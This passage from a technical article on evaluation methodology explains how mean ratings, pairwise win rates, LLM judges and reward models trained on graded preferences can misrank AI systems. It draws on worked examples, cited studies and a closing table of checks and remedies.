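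For an LLM judge, an unrounded average of the possible scores has much the same effect as a finer scale, but the prompt can cancel the benefit. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's unrounded scores identified the better answer 79.3 percent of the time. When the model had to explain its judgement before scoring, the figure fell to 72.7 percent. They suggest that the explanation commits the model to one line of reasoning, which concentrates the probability on fewer scores, so the average behaves almost like a rounded score.

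### Paired comparisons and the size of a win

Asking people which of two outputs is better avoids category numbers altogether. Researchers often turn the answers into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system one score, s, and assumes that

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y))

With only two systems, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that X wins. If X wins 60 percent of comparisons, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and X ranks first.

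Now suppose X wins its 60 percent of prompts by 1 unit of utility each, and loses the other 40 percent by 10 units each. X's lead in expected utility is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

So Y is better by 3.4 units, although X wins the comparison. More comparisons only strengthen the model's evidence for ranking X first.

In general, if X wins a share w of prompts by an average of a units and loses the rest by an average of b, the ranking is a reversal when

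1 < w/(1 − w) < b/a

Here w/(1 − w) is 1.5, so a reversal requires only that the average loss be more than 1.5 times the average win. A five-point rating can get this case right. If X rates one category above Y in each win and four below in each loss, the largest gap the scale allows, X's mean rating is 1.0 below Y's (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0).

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method can solve this problem using comparisons alone. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other more about the second, so they prefer different models. They still give the same answers in every comparison. Any method that uses only those answers will recommend the same model to both developers and be wrong for one of them.

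How consistently people choose one answer over another doesn't reliably show how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, and an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a Bradley-Terry model would treat these two improvements as equally large.

One proposed method is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. In one experiment, people compared answers to three prompts, said how much they would pay for the better ones, and then said which of two models they preferred overall. A training method that used the amounts favored a model the person liked at least as much as the other in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for a method that used only the comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the method using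 amounts matched the person's preference in 32 of these and the method using only comparisons did in 4, while the person had no preference in the other 12.

This is the most direct evidence here that win rates can reverse a real preference between systems, though the systems differed on only three prompts and the dollar amounts were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have spent. They also divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes, as z-scoring does, that people whose answers vary more don't care more.

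### Win rates when people disagree

A similar reversal can occur between people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study what happens when a researcher fits a single Bradley-Terry model to users who each follow their own. The fitted model ranks options by the share of comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Borda score. Gölz and colleagues note that this applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users with different tasks and tastes compare chatbots.

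Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user's chance of choosing X is 1/(1 + e^(−5d)), where d is that user's utility for X minus their utility for Y. Sixty percent of users value X more by 0.4, and the other 40 percent value Y more by 0.9.

| Users | X's lead in utility | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | +0.4 | 88.1% |
| 40 percent | −0.9 | 1.1% |
| Average | −0.12 | 53.3% |

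X wins most comparisons even though Y has the higher average utility. A user's chance of choosing Y can't exceed 100 percent, however strongly they prefer it, so the comparisons give strong preferences too little weight.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can avoid this in every population. When choices are as sensitive to utility as in this example, the best option has, in the worst case, at least about 2.5 times the average utility of the option the method chooses.

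*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers asking the same user to repeat a comparison on the same task. In the example, repeated answers would show that each user in the larger group chooses X 88.1 percent of the time. The logarithm of those odds is 2, and dividing it by 5 gives the true lead of 0.4. The same calculation for the other group gives −0.9, so the average is correctly −0.12.

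The method depends on people being inconsistent to a known degree. Someone who always chooses X provides no information about how much they prefer it, and a decisive person with a slight preference looks like a hesitant person with a strong one. Platforms may also struggle to get many repeated answers from the same user.

### When one disaster disqualifies a system

A mean rating and a win rate each combine outputs into a judgement of the system. The mean lets many small gains make up for a large loss, while the win rate counts every loss equally, regardless of its size. Neither suits a rater for whom a single disastrous output makes a system unusable.

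Suppose one in 10,000 of system X's outputs is a disaster and gets a 1, while the rest deserve and get a 5. System Y's outputs all get a 4. X has a mean rating of 4.9996 and wins 99.99 percent of comparisons with Y, but this rater would choose Y.

We could lower X's mean below 4 by giving the disaster a value below −9,995. But no single value works for someone who rejects X at any failure rate above zero, because each lower rate requires a lower value. Such a preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which concerns gambles on a better and a worse outcome.

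Such a rater may also break the independence condition, which concerns mixing a third lottery into both options. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of two systems, X and Y, that never produce offensive text, and a third system, Z, that sometimes does. The rater prefers X to Y. If we replace a share q of the outputs of both with outputs from Z, both may become unusable, and the rater no longer cares which one they get. But the difference in expected utility is now

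(1 − q) × (expected utility of X − expected utility of Y)

This is still positive. The value of the offensive text cancels out, so lowering that value can't make the two systems equal. Expected utility therefore can't describe this rater, and even perfect ratings with equal steps wouldn't help. Whitfill and Slocum's proof that amounts of money can identify the best model also assumes independence.

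Replacing the mean with a more cautious score doesn't solve the problem either. When an LLM judge is unsure how to score an answer, Wang and colleagues suggest subtracting a measure of downside spread from the mean, or using the first percentile of the possible scores. Subtracting the spread raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench slightly, from 88.0 to 88.4 percent. But applying these rules to system X's outputs still leaves X ahead, because its downside spread is only 0.04 and its first percentile is 5.

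It is safer to count disastrous failures separately, exclude any system that exceeds a limit, and rank the rest by their ratings, but this requires many outputs. A researcher has to see about 30,000 outputs without such a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system produces fewer than one in 10,000. Asking raters to judge whole systems, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky did with stories, lets them apply their own rule, but a rater who reads five stories is very unlikely to see a failure this rare.

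### Reward models trained on graded preferences

Developers use reward models to score far more outputs than people could rate. A reward model trained by regression to minimize the squared error between its scores and people's ratings learns to predict the mean rating, including any error from unequal steps, open end categories or lenient raters. If the reward model is trained on comparisons instead, its scores usually come from a Bradley-Terry model, and the size of each win is lost.

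Many datasets now contain graded preferences, in which annotators say that one answer is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another. Developers have mostly chosen the value of each grade by hand. For example, Meta experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades when training Llama 2. Choosing values by hand has the same weakness as numbering the categories of a Likert item.

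Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the steps from the data instead. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores plays the role of the latent judgement. Cut-points divide this difference into grades, as in ordered probit but with a logistic curve:

P(grade ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cut-point k − difference in scores))

Training adjusts the scores and cut-points together to maximize the probability of the annotators' grades. The most successful version uses symmetric cut-points, so "slightly better" and "slightly worse" cover equally wide ranges.

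They trained three small language models on two datasets with seven grades, and compared this version with three methods that use fixed values. The table shows how accurately each reward model identified the better answer on two benchmarks. The fixed-value column uses whichever of the three methods did best in each case:

| Dataset and model | RewardBench, fixed values | RewardBench, learned cut-points | RM-Bench, fixed values | RM-Bench, learned cut-points |
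|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7% | 76.8% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5% | 80.7% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6% | 74.9% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0% | 76.4% | 60.9% | 61.5% |

Learned cut-points win 7 of the 12 comparisons. The test is demanding because a developer wouldn't know in advance which fixed-value method would do best. Averaged over the six RewardBench results, learned cut-points are about 2 to 5 points more accurate than any one of the three fixed-value methods.

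The learned version also predicted the grades better. On 448 new examples, it predicted 30 percent of grades exactly and 73 percent to within one grade. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained the other reward models first and added cut-points afterwards, the best figures were 16 and 49 percent.

They also report that when it scored the wrong answer higher, the average gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Some of this difference may come from the training method, which penalizes large cut-points and could therefore shrink all the scores. A fairer comparison would divide each gap by the typical difference between that model's scores.

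Whitfill and Slocum instead used regression to train a language model directly on the amounts people said they would pay, without a separate reward model. On new examples, it favored the better answer about as often as a model trained on comparisons (51.6 versus 51.1 percent). It did better than the comparison model when they weighted each example by the amount people would pay (56.7 versus 52.8 percent). It did worse on differences of style alone (55.6 versus 66.7 percent), as we would expect from a method that gives small improvements less weight.

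As far as these studies show, nobody has compared the two approaches on the same data. Grades are easier to give than amounts. Even fixed values of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better" would put Y first in the 60–40 case, because 0.6 × 1 is less than 0.4 × 3. But the top grade has no upper limit, like the top category of a rating scale. If X is slightly better on four prompts and catastrophically worse on a fifth, X gets a total of 4 and Y gets 3. Learned cut-points may change these numbers, but they can't distinguish a serious error from a catastrophic one when both get the same grade.

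### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists a check and a remedy for each cause of reversal. C\* measures how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse a result.

| Cause | Check | Remedy | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal steps | Compare the shares above each category; if they cross, calculate C\* | Set the value of each category from choices between gambles | Choices between gambles follow expected utility |
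| Rounding | See whether the lead is under one category and one option hardly varies | Use a finer scale | Raters use the extra points, in equal steps |
| Unequal spread | Compare spreads and the shares in the end categories | Fit an ordered probit with separate spreads | Judgements are normal on the scale that matters |
| Strict and lenient raters | See whether the same people rated both options | Have everyone rate both, in random order | Severity doesn't depend on the option |
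| Raters with different ranges | Compare the mean with the majority's choice | Z-score the ratings, or give raters shared best and worst examples | Everyone's preferences deserve the same range |
| Groups with different standards | Have both groups rate the same vignettes | Adjust the ratings using the vignettes | Both groups understand the vignettes in the same way |
| Options judged separately | Ask other people to choose between them | Show the options together, or give the typical range of each attribute | The side-by-side judgement is the one that matters |
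| Wins and losses of different sizes | Ask how much better the preferred output is | Use graded preferences or stated amounts | Sizes are comparable across prompts and people |
| Disqualifying outputs | Count disasters separately | Exclude systems above a limit, then rank the rest | The sample is large enough to contain rare failures |
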